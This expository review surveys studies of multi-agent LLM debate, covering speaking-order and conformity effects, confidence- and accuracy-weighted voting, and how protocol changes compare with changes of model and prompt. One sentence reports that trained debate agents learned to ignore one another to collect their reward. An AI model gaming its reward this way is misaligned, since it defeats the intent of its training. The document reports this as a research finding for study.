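In a sequential debate, only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else, so the speaking order is part of the protocol. As calculated earlier, three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% by majority vote. If the second and third speakers always repeat the first, the group is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. If the agents differ in ability or favour different verdicts, the order also matters because it determines whose answer the others repeat.

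The most detailed comparison of the two formats is *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* by Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025, revised 2026). They found that the model that revises least in one format can be the one that conforms most in the other.

### A thousand disputes with no answer key

The cases come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers who is to blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from early 2025, removed unsuitable ones, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. An agent could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or answer that more information was needed.

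GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated these cases in pairs, using both formats, and in groups of three, speaking in turn. The turn-based debates covered every possible speaking order, and the main experiments totaled more than 30,000 debates. Each agent gave a verdict and up to two paragraphs of explanation. Agents were identified to one another only by number. A debate ended when all agents agreed, or after four rounds. The prompt described agreement as desirable but gave priority to the correct verdict.

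In the simultaneous pairs, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict only 0.6% to 3.1% of the time, depending on its partner, while the other two models changed theirs 28% to 41% of the time. As a result, the final verdicts in pairs that included GPT-4.1 mostly matched its initial ones.

GPT-4.1 conformed much more often in the sequential format. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round because GPT-4.1 agreed at once. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only 40% ended in the first round. That 40% is probably close to how often the two models would agree without seeing each other's verdicts, because Claude hardly reacts to an earlier speaker (estimates below). If so, GPT-4.1 gave up the verdict it would have chosen alone on about half of the dilemmas. Gemini also conformed when it spoke second, and roughly 90% of those debates ended in the first round with either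 partner.

The groups of three agreed on virtually every dilemma, but the verdict depended on the order. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, the group found the author not at fault in over 70% of cases. When Claude answered second, this effect disappeared. Alone, GPT-4.1 chose "not at fault" in 75% to 77% of cases, Claude in 51% to 53% and Gemini in 26% to 27%, so the group's verdicts in the first order were close to GPT-4.1's own preferences. This is probably because Gemini, answering second, adopts GPT-4.1's verdict, and Claude then receives two matching verdicts. When Claude is second, Gemini receives two different verdicts before it answers.

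### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarise the debates with a multinomial model, which predicts how likely each verdict is. It gives every verdict v a score when model m judges dilemma d:

score(v) = θ(m,v) + φ(d,v) + α(m) × own(v) + γ_prev(m) × prev(v) + γ_within(m) × within(v)

The first term, θ, is how much the model favours that verdict in general, and φ is how well the verdict suits the particular dilemma. The term own(v) is 1 if the model chose v in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. Of the other agents' votes for v, prev(v) counts those from the previous round and within(v) counts those already cast in the current round. The two γ values measure conformity to these votes. In a simultaneous debate, within(v) is always 0. The probability of a verdict is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all five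 verdicts.

Adding γ to a verdict's score multiplies its odds by e^γ, the odds ratio. A verdict with a probability of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. For GPT-4.1, γ_within is 2.22, so the odds ratio is 9.20. One earlier vote in the same round raises the odds to 3.94 and the probability to 3.94/4.94, or about 80%. The table gives each odds ratio and the probability it produces for a verdict that starts at 30%.

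| Model | Own verdict in the previous round | One vote by another agent in the previous round | One vote earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 → 78% | 1.30 → 36% | 9.20 → 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 → 65% | 1.47 → 39% | 1.03 → 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 → 54% | 0.99 → 30% | 5.21 → 69% |

GPT-4.1 has both the highest inertia and the highest conformity within a round. It can have both because inertia has no effect when an agent first speaks, since it has no previous verdict. Suppose GPT-4.1 on its own would find the author not at fault with probability 60% and blame both sides with probability 20%, while Claude blames both. In a simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 will probably begin with "not at fault". If it does, in the second round its own verdict multiplies the weight of "not at fault" by 8.31, while Claude's multiplies the weight of blaming both sides by only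 1.30, so GPT-4.1 keeps its verdict 92% of the time. If Claude speaks first in a sequential debate, its verdict multiplies the weight of blaming both sides by 9.20, and GPT-4.1 blames both sides 70% of the time.

This conformity may partly be persuasion, since each vote came with an explanation. But persuasion probably wasn't the main cause, because GPT-4.1 also received Claude's explanations after each simultaneous round and hardly ever changed its verdict.

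The formula fits much better when each model has its own conformity values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared versions of it by AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The AIC was 92,233 with θ and φ alone and 85,263 with inertia added. It fell to 81,363 with two conformity values shared by all models, and to 77,734 with separate values for each model. A still better version, at 75,640, also gives other agents' votes more weight when they match the model's own last verdict. This version lowers most of the estimates, but GPT-4.1 still ranks first, Gemini second and Claude last on conformity within a round.

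### Other prompts and other models

Removing the stated goals from the prompt did not change how often agents revised their verdicts in simultaneous debates. When the prompt made agreement as important as correctness, all three models revised more. GPT-4.1's revision rate increased the most but remained far below the others'. Sachdeva and van Nuenen report that the share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT-4.1, but rose from 11.5% to 12.9% for Claude and Gemini. Their statement that agreement did not increase is therefore true only of the last pair. When the prompt told agents to concentrate on convincing their opponent, they revised less and failed to agree in 15% to 24% of debates. These tests used only the simultaneous format, so they do not show whether a prompt could stop GPT-4.1 from following an earlier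 speaker.

The prospect of a debate may itself change a model's verdict. In the first simultaneous round, before reading anything from its partner, Gemini chose "not at fault" in about 51% of cases, nearly twice its rate when judging alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. The solo and debate prompts also differed in other ways, such as the length of the explanation, so the debate framing may not be the only cause.

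A further 15,000 debates used open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had high inertia, like GPT-4.1, but it tended to move away from what it had just read. Its γ_within was −0.70, which means that one earlier vote for a verdict would lower its probability of choosing that verdict from 30% to about 18%. Llama 3.1 took part only in simultaneous debates. The 8B version revised 45% of the time, more than any other model, but frequent revision does not produce agreement if an agent keeps switching, and 28% to 31% of its debates failed to reach agreement, compared with 8% to 15% for the 70B version.

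Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each condition once, so they cannot say how many individual verdicts would change in a repeat run. But the gap between 90% and 40%, over 1,000 dilemmas, is far too large to be sampling noise. They also note that newer models, which reason before answering, have superseded the ones they tested. Because the four models in the study responded so differently to an earlier vote, the estimates are a poor guide to other models.

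### Speaking order on questions with a known answer

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong agent in a group with two copies of a weaker model. The strong agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and the weaker models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. Each of ten such pairings answered 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics, at temperature 0. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the group's answer was the majority choice among their final answers.

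Xu and colleagues also had each model answer alone. They then took the cases where the strong and weak models disagreed and the group chose one of their two answers, and defined the strong model's influence as the share of these in which the group chose the strong model's answer. The table shows this influence in per cent, averaged over the pairings and the four tests.

| Setting | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
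|---|---|---|
| Weak agent alone | – | 41.3 |
| Strong agent alone | – | 62.3 |
| Strong agent speaks last | 58.8 | 66.4 |
| Strong agent speaks last, with a "low agreeableness" prompt | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Strong agent speaks first | 79.8 | 68.8 |

Moving the strong agent from last to first raised its influence by 21 percentage points and accuracy by 2.3. About 45% of questions were used to measure influence, so the move changed at least 9% of decisions. Accuracy rose by much less because the weaker agents were sometimes right, and because some changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

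Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but the two orders differ in another way. An agent that speaks last in the first round follows two copies of one model, the second of which has already read the first's answer. The last agent therefore usually faces a majority, which might sway it in any format. Testing the strong agent in the middle position would help separate the two causes. The effect was smaller when the strong agent was much better than the others. According to their fitted line, the difference in influence is about 26 points when the models' solo accuracies are 8 points apart, and about 15 points when they are 36 points apart.

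All of these debates were sequential, so they do not show which format is more accurate. The closest evidence on questions with known answers is Kaesberg's finding that groups do better when agents write their first solutions independently. A simultaneous format guarantees this in the first round, but the finding does not show whether agents should also answer at the same time in later rounds.

Order effects last longer in some studies than in others. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate in all six orders. In the early rounds, every agent's attitude was further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes were about the same whether the first speaker had been neutral or opinionated. In Xu and colleagues' experiments,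 the effect was still present after four rounds. When a protocol stops at the first agreement, as in the Reddit study, the discussion ends before the effect can fade.

*CalBench* (2026) has agents take turns to negotiate meeting times. Speaking first affected how much private information an agent gave away, but not how good its schedule was. On average, first speakers' schedules scored 1.84 worse than the best possible schedule, and the others' scored 1.86 worse. This compares speakers within the same negotiations, so a different speaking order could still have produced different meetings.

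### Order effects without taking turns

A simultaneous debate has no speaking order, but each agent still reads the other answers one after another in its prompt. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, changed only the order of these answers. Ten copies of one model debated logic, geometry and mathematics problems for one round, and the researchers used the answer key to put correct answers last. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 22.8 points on both the logic and the geometry problems. GPT-4o-mini gained 3 to 4 points.

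In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the bias is in the opposite direction. Two debaters write their arguments at the same time, one for a correct statement and one for an incorrect one, and a model judges between them. The figures below show the accuracy, in per cent, of judges that the study calls "grounded", most of which were right before the debate.

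| Judge | Before the debate | Correct argument shown first | Correct argument shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama | 81.0 | 86.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemma | 77.0 | 94.8 | 29.3 |

A researcher who tested only one order could conclude either that debate helps these judges or that it does serious harm, depending on the order chosen. If both orders are equally common, accuracy averages 74.1% for Qwen, 70.0% for Llama and 62.1% for Gemma, so on balance the debate made all three less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such order effect.

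The two studies differ in their models, the number of answers, and whether the reader is a debater or a judge. Any of these differences could explain why the models favoured the last position in one study and the first in the other. A designer therefore has to test the models being used before trying to correct the effect by always placing certain answers at one end of the list.

### Whether a random or rotated order helps

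Drawing a new order for every case gives each agent the same average advantage, but the order still affects each individual decision. If a random draw decides whether Claude or GPT-4.1 goes first, two people with identical disputes could get different verdicts because of the draw. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a random order and a fixed one. This is unsurprising with copies of one model, because a fixed order then has no systematic link to which agent is right. The large gains from moving correct answers to the end show that position still mattered in each debate.

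Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale and with newer models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Agents chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one run, 1,440 agents did this independently. In eight other runs, 720 agents acted one after another and saw how many recommendations each song already had. Each run used copies of a single model, and the experiment covered 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

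The counts changed every model's recommendations, and the eight runs ended with different favourites. This happened even when each agent saw the titles in a new random order, which shows that shuffling a list cannot remove an effect that comes from the votes themselves. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent run did. The recommendations of non-reasoning models moved 2.4 times as far from the independent ones as those of reasoning models did. The agents saw only counts, without arguments, and could not revise their choices, so a debate might correct more of its early accidents.

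Rotating the order between rounds has no effect on a debate that ends in the first round, as nearly 90% of those between Claude and GPT-4.1 did when Claude began. Rotating it between cases doesn't balance who follows whom. If three agents speak in the order GPT-4.1, Gemini, Claude, and the first speaker moves to the end after each case, every agent starts equally often, but Gemini never speaks directly after Claude. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that an agent's place relative to the others matters as well as its position, and only the full set of six orders balances both. Running all six on every case and voting on the results would remove the dependence on any one order, but it takes six times as many runs. Running one order and its reverse takes only two runs per case, and if their results disagree, the order may have decided the outcome.

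A remedy can also target particular agents. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the "low agreeableness" prompt recovered 1.6 of the 2.3 points of accuracy lost when the strong agent spoke late. But a designer has to know which agent is strongest to use this prompt, and could then let that agent speak first instead. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no answer key. It puts the answer that most agents share at the end of the list, which gained 8.8 points with Qwen2.5-3B on the logic problems and 2 points with GPT-4o-mini. Since this gives the majority more weight, it could make it harder for a correct minority to win.

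The most direct remedy is to have every agent answer independently before any of them speaks in turn. Motger and colleagues describe hybrid formats that alternate simultaneous and sequential phases in this way, though they are more complex to run. The Reddit estimates suggest how much this might help. In the example above, GPT-4.1 chose "not at fault" only 23% of the time when it spoke after Claude. If it had already committed to that verdict in an independent round, and Claude then spoke first in the next round, the same formula gives 66%. That is still well below the 92% in the simultaneous format.

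Random timing does not remove the effect either. In one experiment in *Physics of Agents* (2026), agents first answer alone and then update at random moments, about four times each. An agent that updates late still reads what others have just written.

Sequential debate is also slower because each agent has to wait for the ones before it, as *CortexDebate* (2025) notes. Three agents that speak in turn for four rounds produce twelve responses one after another. In a simultaneous debate, they can produce each round's three responses in parallel, so the wait is only four responses long.

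## Weighting votes by confidence or past accuracy

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a strong agent gained influence by speaking first. A designer can also increase its influence directly by giving its vote more weight. In a weighted vote, every agent has a weight, and an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the agents that chose it. The answer with the highest score wins. With equal weights, this is an ordinary plurality vote.

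The simplest weight is stated confidence, a number, say from 0 to 100, that each agent gives along with its answer. Models tend to give high numbers whether or not they are right, so some designers recalibrate them by replacing each number with the accuracy that such answers had on questions with a known answer. Confidence can also be measured from token probabilities, as LASE does for its leader, which needs no extra request. All of these weights can differ from question to question, but measured accuracy is a single number for each model, the share of test questions it got right, so it gives copies of one model equal weight.

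### The best weights for independent agents

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Each agent is right with its own probability p, whichever option is correct, and the agents' errors are independent. If A is correct, the probability of the votes is the product of p for every agent that chose A and 1 − p for every agent that chose B. If B is correct, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that A is correct:

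odds of A = (product of p/(1 − p) over A's voters) / (product of p/(1 − p) over B's voters)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. A is then the more likely answer whenever its voters have the larger sum of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

The best weight for an agent's vote is the log-odds that the agent is right, so an agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no other rule with the same information is more accurate on average.

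Take three agents with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first votes for A and the other two vote for B.

| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2 | B |
| Raw accuracy | 0.9 | 1.2 | B |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 0.81 | A |

When the two weaker agents both disagree with the first, the first is right 80% of the time. Such splits occur on 18% of questions, so that is the flip rate between equal and log-odds weights. Equal voting is right on 79.2% of questions overall. The log-odds vote always follows the first agent, so it is right on 90%. A weighted vote can beat its best member only if the others' combined weight exceeds that member's. It would take six agents with an accuracy of 0.6, voting together, to outweigh the first.

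With three agents and a two-option question, weighting votes by raw confidence always gives the same result as a majority vote. An agent should never be less than 50% confident in its own answer, so any two weights add up to at least 1, and the third cannot exceed their sum. Raw accuracies fail here for the same reason.

For K options, the best weight is log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)), provided that wrong answers are spread evenly. With ten options, the first agent has a weight of 4.39 and the other two have 2.60 each, so the pair now wins by 5.21 to 4.39. Two independent agents would rarely make the same mistake when there are nine possible wrong answers, so their agreement is stronger evidence. If all agents are equally accurate, the best weights are equal, which is the same as plurality voting.

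### Overconfidence and shared errors

The derivation needs accurate values of p and independent errors, and language models often provide neither.

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the second agent in the example reports 95% confidence on every question but is right on only 60%. Its log-odds weight rises from 0.41 to 2.94, more than the other two agents' combined 2.60, so it decides every question. The group's accuracy falls to 60%, compared with 79.2% for an equal vote. Raw weights would have reduced accuracy less, since 0.95 cannot outweigh the other two agents combined. Log-odds weights exaggerate differences near 100%, which helps when high confidence is justified but can sharply lower accuracy when it isn't.

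Measured accuracy has a similar problem when the test is small. An agent that gets 18 of 20 questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 70% to 97%, which corresponds to weights from about 0.8 to 3.5. An agent that gets all 20 right would receive an infinite weight, so a designer has to cap the weights or test on more questions.

Shared errors make agreement look like better evidence than it is. If the two weaker agents always give the same answer, they win every equal vote, and accuracy falls from 79.2% to 60%. The log-odds vote still follows the first agent and stays at 90%, but only because the pair is weak. If both were 80% accurate, their combined weight would be 2.77, enough to outvote the first agent's 2.20. The group would then be right 92.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if they always agreed. That is ten points below its best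 member, so two agents that always agree should together get the weight of one.

### Confidence in the final vote

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) was an early test of confidence weights. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1, then discussed the question for up to three rounds, stopping once all three agreed. If they still disagreed after the last round, a vote weighted by confidence decided the answer.

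Before the vote, a fixed rule converted each confidence into a weight. A confidence of exactly 1 stayed at 1, 0.9 became 0.8, 0.8 became 0.5, 0.7 became 0.3, and anything up to 0.6 became 0.1. The weights for 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are almost exactly proportional to the log-odds of those confidences (2.20, 1.39 and 0.85), though Chen and colleagues present the rule as a simple rescaling. The rule also avoids the infinite weight that log-odds would give a confidence of 1.

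The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 questions from each test.

| Weights | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76 | 83 |
| Raw confidence | 78 | 84 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 79 | 85 |

Each percentage point is one question. Four other sets of recalibrated weights scored between 77% and 79% on StrategyQA and between 82% and 84% on GSM8K, so the choice among plausible weights mattered about as much as the choice between weighted and equal votes. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues report 77.1% for the equal vote on StrategyQA. It is also hard to credit the weights for the two-point gain from raw confidence on that test, because its questions are yes-or-no. With three agents, raw weights can overturn a majority on such questions only when two agents report very low confidence.

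By the third round, the three agents agreed on every question, so weighting their votes could no longer change the result. Removing confidence from both the discussion and the vote lowered accuracy on StrategyQA from 79.0% to 77.7%, which is within the variation between runs. Replacing the three different models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy to 72.2%. Taking the most confident agent's answer scored 74.7%, worse than an equal vote.

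### Confidence during the discussion

Agents can also use confidence scores while they revise their answers. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The agents answered independently, then spoke in turn for two rounds and saw each other's confidence scores. The more confident agent's final answer became the group's decision. In the debates without confidence scores, a random draw settled any remaining disagreement.

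Lin and Hooi used both stated confidence and token probabilities, raw and recalibrated. Their main recalibration method, Platt scaling, turns a score s into 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B)), with A and B fitted for each model on 200 to 1,000 questions with known answers. On MMLU, recalibration reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 14–15 points to 2–8 points for the three models.

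The next table combines results from both pairs of models on four tests: MMLU, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and BIGGSM (long arithmetic problems). The middle column covers first-round disagreements in which one agent was right and the two agents' confidences differed. All figures are percentages.

| Confidence score | Right agent was more confident | Group accuracy |
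|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.7 |
| Token probabilities, raw | 60 | 74.4 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 67 | 76.0 |
| Stated, raw | 51 | 75.1 |
| Stated, recalibrated | 68 | 76.3 |

Most of the gain came from the discussion, although the groups without confidence were also at a disadvantage because they had to settle disagreements by chance. With recalibrated stated confidence, the average accuracy of the individual agents' final answers was 75.6%, up from 72.4% without confidence. Choosing the surer agent's answer added only another 0.7 points.

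The confidence scores may not have caused most of the gain either. The right agent stated higher raw confidence in 51% of disagreements, about the rate expected by chance, yet accuracy still rose by 2.4 points. The prompts that included confidence scores also told agents to pay special attention to them and to examine doubtful answers further, which may have made the agents check more carefully. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* tests the effect of visible confidence scores separately, on logic puzzles. Kaesberg found no clear benefit from showing agents confidence scores at the voting stage.

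Recalibration added another 1.2 to 1.6 points, and the BIGGSM results suggest how. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on these problems, raw token probabilities were higher for the right agent in 22 of 98 cases, and recalibrated ones in 84 of 103. Platt scaling does not normally change the order of one model's own scores, so the improvement must come from putting the two models on a common scale, which in effect shows which model is better at the task. Phi-4 alone scored 76.0% and GPT-4o-mini 62.8%. Their debate scored 69.3% without confidence, 69.4% with raw token probabilities and 74.7% with recalibrated ones. As in the three-agent example, good weights brought the group's accuracy close to that of its best member but not above it.

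Using three agents, Lin and Hooi found a smaller gain from confidence. With recalibrated scores, average accuracy differed by about half a point or less between speaking in turn and answering simultaneously.

### Why informative confidence can make debate improve

In the martingale model described earlier, debate brings no expected gain because every answer an agent reads counts equally. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changes one step. Instead of adding one to the number for an option, the agent adds the confidence of the answer. Let S be the sum of the agent's numbers before the round, p its chance of being correct, W the total confidence of the answers it reads, and q the share of W that belongs to correct answers. Its new chance of being correct is

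p′ = (Sp + Wq) / (S + W)

This is a weighted average of p and q, so the agent improves whenever q is larger than p. If correct answers tend to come with higher confidence, q is larger than p on average, and the agent's belief tends to move towards the correct answer.

For example, take the five agents with belief (3, 2) again, each of which is right with probability 0.6. If correct answers have a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, the expected belief after one round rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If the confidences are the other way round, it falls to 0.54. (The published proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, which is only approximately right, but these figures are exact.)

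The study therefore trained models to report more informative confidence. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On hard questions, training raised this from 58% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 64% to 76% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of a model's repeated samples that gave the same answer was more informative than the confidence it stated, scoring about 85% for both models.

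A second stage of training rewarded agents for correct answers and suitable confidence during debate. At first, the agents learned to ignore each other and output only an answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree". Five copies of one model then debated over five rounds. For some groups, a program picked the starting drafts from ten candidates to include as many different answers as possible. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six tests.

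| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied drafts | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied drafts, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Training with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied drafts, training with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Of the two trained versions of debate that started from varied drafts, the one with confidence scored 2.0 points higher with Qwen and 0.9 higher with Llama. It scored higher on every test except GSM8K with Llama, where it was 0.1 points behind. Debate with confidence training also beat the initial vote, by 1.2 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama, but this is a less fair measure of the effect of confidence. The vote used untrained models and five samples, while the varied drafts used ten samples and the training also rewarded correct answers.

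Agents do not simply add up confidences, as one printed example shows. The question was which phase the Moon is in when it sets at noon. Two agents chose "full" with confidence 3 each on a scale from 0 to 10, two chose "waning crescent" with 2 and 3, and one chose "third quarter" with 2. "Full" had the most total confidence, but one of the agents that chose it switched to "third quarter", the correct answer, after reading the argument for it.

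### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Measuring a model's accuracy requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how often the models agree. On a question with two options, two independent models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

In the three-agent example, the first agent agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and the weaker two agree with each other on 52%. The three products are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, which shows without an answer key that the first agent's accuracy is 0.9. Ai and colleagues fit all the accuracies to the observed agreement rates in a similar way, then use those accuracies to set the weights.

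The method can fail badly when models share errors, because it treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. If the two weaker agents always agree with each other, the same calculation estimates their accuracy at 100% and the first agent's at 58%. The weighted vote then follows the pair and is right only 60% of the time.

Ai and colleagues combined answers from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 on three tasks: choosing the better of two responses (UltraFeedback), MMLU, and predicting which mothers would drop out of a telephone health programme (ARMMAN). In practice, the models' errors were independent enough for a modest gain.

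| Task | Majority | Estimated log-odds weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The weights added between 0.5 and 1.5 points. On MMLU, the best single model did better still, but a designer could not identify it without an answer key. Choosing either the stronger or the weaker model from each of four families gave 16 possible groups, and one version of the weights beat the majority vote in 47 of 48 comparisons. The best method's lead ranged from 0.5 to 14.2 points.

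With four agents, the weights may help mainly by breaking ties. Ai and colleagues also tested 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The correct answer can get at most two votes on these questions, so a majority vote can be right only by luck in a 2–2 tie. The majority vote scored 17.2% and the weighted vote 24.8%. A single correct vote could win only by outweighing two wrong ones, so most of the gain must come from settling ties in favour of the better models. An odd number of agents would produce fewer ties and probably a smaller gain.

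When Ai and colleagues used all eight models, weighted voting still beat majority voting by up to 2.2 points. But the weighted group of eight was 0.7 to 1.7 points less accurate than the weighted group of four. With correct weights and independent errors, adding a model should never make the group less accurate, so either the estimated accuracies were wrong or the weaker models shared errors with the others.

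### Weighting samples from one model

In a uniform group, weights have to come from the answers to each question. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, took 128 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to each of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. If all eight answers agree, the group keeps its whole vote. The more they differ, the more of its vote it passes to groups with similar written reasoning, which may pass some of it on again, until every vote has been assigned to an answer.

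Delegation scored 42.2% and a majority vote of the 16 groups scored 40.7%. Picking a correct answer whenever at least one group gave one would have scored 44.7%. Among the 8,099 questions without a near-unanimous vote, delegation alone was right on 366 and the majority vote alone on 185, so switching from the vote to delegation lost about one correct answer for every two it gained. In one philosophy question, delegation overturned a wrong majority of 10 groups to 6.

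The 1.5-point gain may overstate the value of confidence. Sakai and colleagues counted every tie in the majority vote as wrong, whereas delegation rarely produces a tie. They also counted 16 group choices rather than all 128 answers, which leaves out how much each group agreed, and delegation uses that information. A version of delegation that let groups keep more of their vote when their answers disagreed still beat the majority vote by 1.0 points. A plain count of all 128 answers with random tie-breaking would be a better baseline.

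Asking the model whether its own answer was correct did not help. Its replies scored 47% on the informativeness measure above, slightly worse than chance.

### How much weights can change

A simulation by Ai and colleagues indicates how much weighting votes could improve accuracy under ideal conditions. Four agents have accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, their errors are independent, and the designer knows the accuracies exactly. With two options, a majority vote is right on 85.1% of questions and a log-odds vote on 91.4%, but the best agent alone reaches 90.3%. With ten options, both methods do better, at 95.5% and 96.8%, because wrong votes scatter and seldom beat the correct answer.

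The cleaner comparisons with real models show gains of about half a point to two points from weighting votes. The gains are small because weights cannot change a unanimous vote and seldom overturn a large majority. Switching between ranked voting rules has a similar effect, for a similar reason. Weights matter most when the agents differ greatly in ability, but a designer who has tested the models should first check whether the strongest one does better alone. For copies of one model, there is little reason to ask for stated confidence, because taking more samples and counting them equally already uses the more reliable signal.

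On a contested question, the weights lose their justification because there is no answer key to define a model's accuracy, p. Stated confidence can still change the decision, but no one can check whether the confident agent deserves its extra influence. Accuracy estimates based on agreement can also be calculated, but they measure how typical a model's verdicts are. If three models usually blame the poster in Reddit disputes and a fourth usually does not, the fourth gets the smallest weight because it disagrees.

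## Protocol effects beside model choice and prompt wording

Weighting votes usually changed accuracy by two points or less. Switching to a better model or rewriting the prompt might improve accuracy more. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate beats a single agent, but its results also allow a comparison of changes to the protocol, model and prompt.

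### One sentence in the prompt

One study tested five published debate methods with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B on nine tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each debate used about six model calls per question. Single agents answered the same questions, either with a plain prompt or with the added sentence "Let's think step by step".

None of the five methods was significantly better than the single agent with the extra sentence in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. Debate usually did better than the plain prompt (in 34 of 45 comparisons with GPT-4o-mini). Many earlier papers had made only this weaker comparison, so some of the gains they credited to debate could have come from the extra sentence.

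The published scores for GPT-4o-mini show the effects of the sentence and the debate separately. Averaged over the nine tests, one agent scored 71.4% with the plain prompt and 77.0% with the sentence. Three agents that debated for two rounds and then voted (the method of Du and colleagues, called Society of Minds) scored 74.3% with the plain prompt and 78.2% with the sentence. So the sentence added 5.6 points without debate and 3.8 with it, while debate added 2.9 points without the sentence and 1.1 with it.

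Even the last 1.1 points probably come from having several answers to count. On the seven tests where a program can count answers, a majority vote on independent answers averaged 80.4% and the debate averaged 80.5%, both with the sentence. The choice of model mattered far more. One agent with the sentence scored 56.1% over the nine tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 68.0% on the 70B version.

Changing the number of agents or rounds rarely changed how a group compared with a single agent. Zhang and colleagues tried up to nine agents and four rounds on three of the tests. The one clear exception was the Exchange-of-Thought method, which overtook the single agent on GSM8K as its group grew from three agents to nine.

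They then mixed models by having the program choose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent spoke. They report relative gains of 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two uniform groups. A designer who has both models would instead compare the mixed group with the better uniform one, which was GPT-4o-mini. Compared with that group, mixing raised the score by 2.4 points for Society of Minds, 2.3 for Exchange-of-Thought and 0.3 for a third method, and lowered it by 1.7 for a fourth. The best mixed debate scored 76.7%, no better than a single GPT-4o-mini agent with the extra sentence.

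Mixing models and adding the sentence worked together to some extent. Society of Minds with both scored 79.3%, 1.1 points above the uniform group with the sentence. The gain came from the five knowledge tests, where it averaged 2.2 points, while the mathematics and programming scores hardly changed. Two models trained on different data probably know different facts, and a group can use either model's knowledge if the agents recognise the right answer.

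### Six factors on logic puzzles

Wu, Li and Li changed one factor at a time in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, using puzzles whose answers a program can check. In each puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies can do either. The agents read one statement from each character and have to work out everyone's role.

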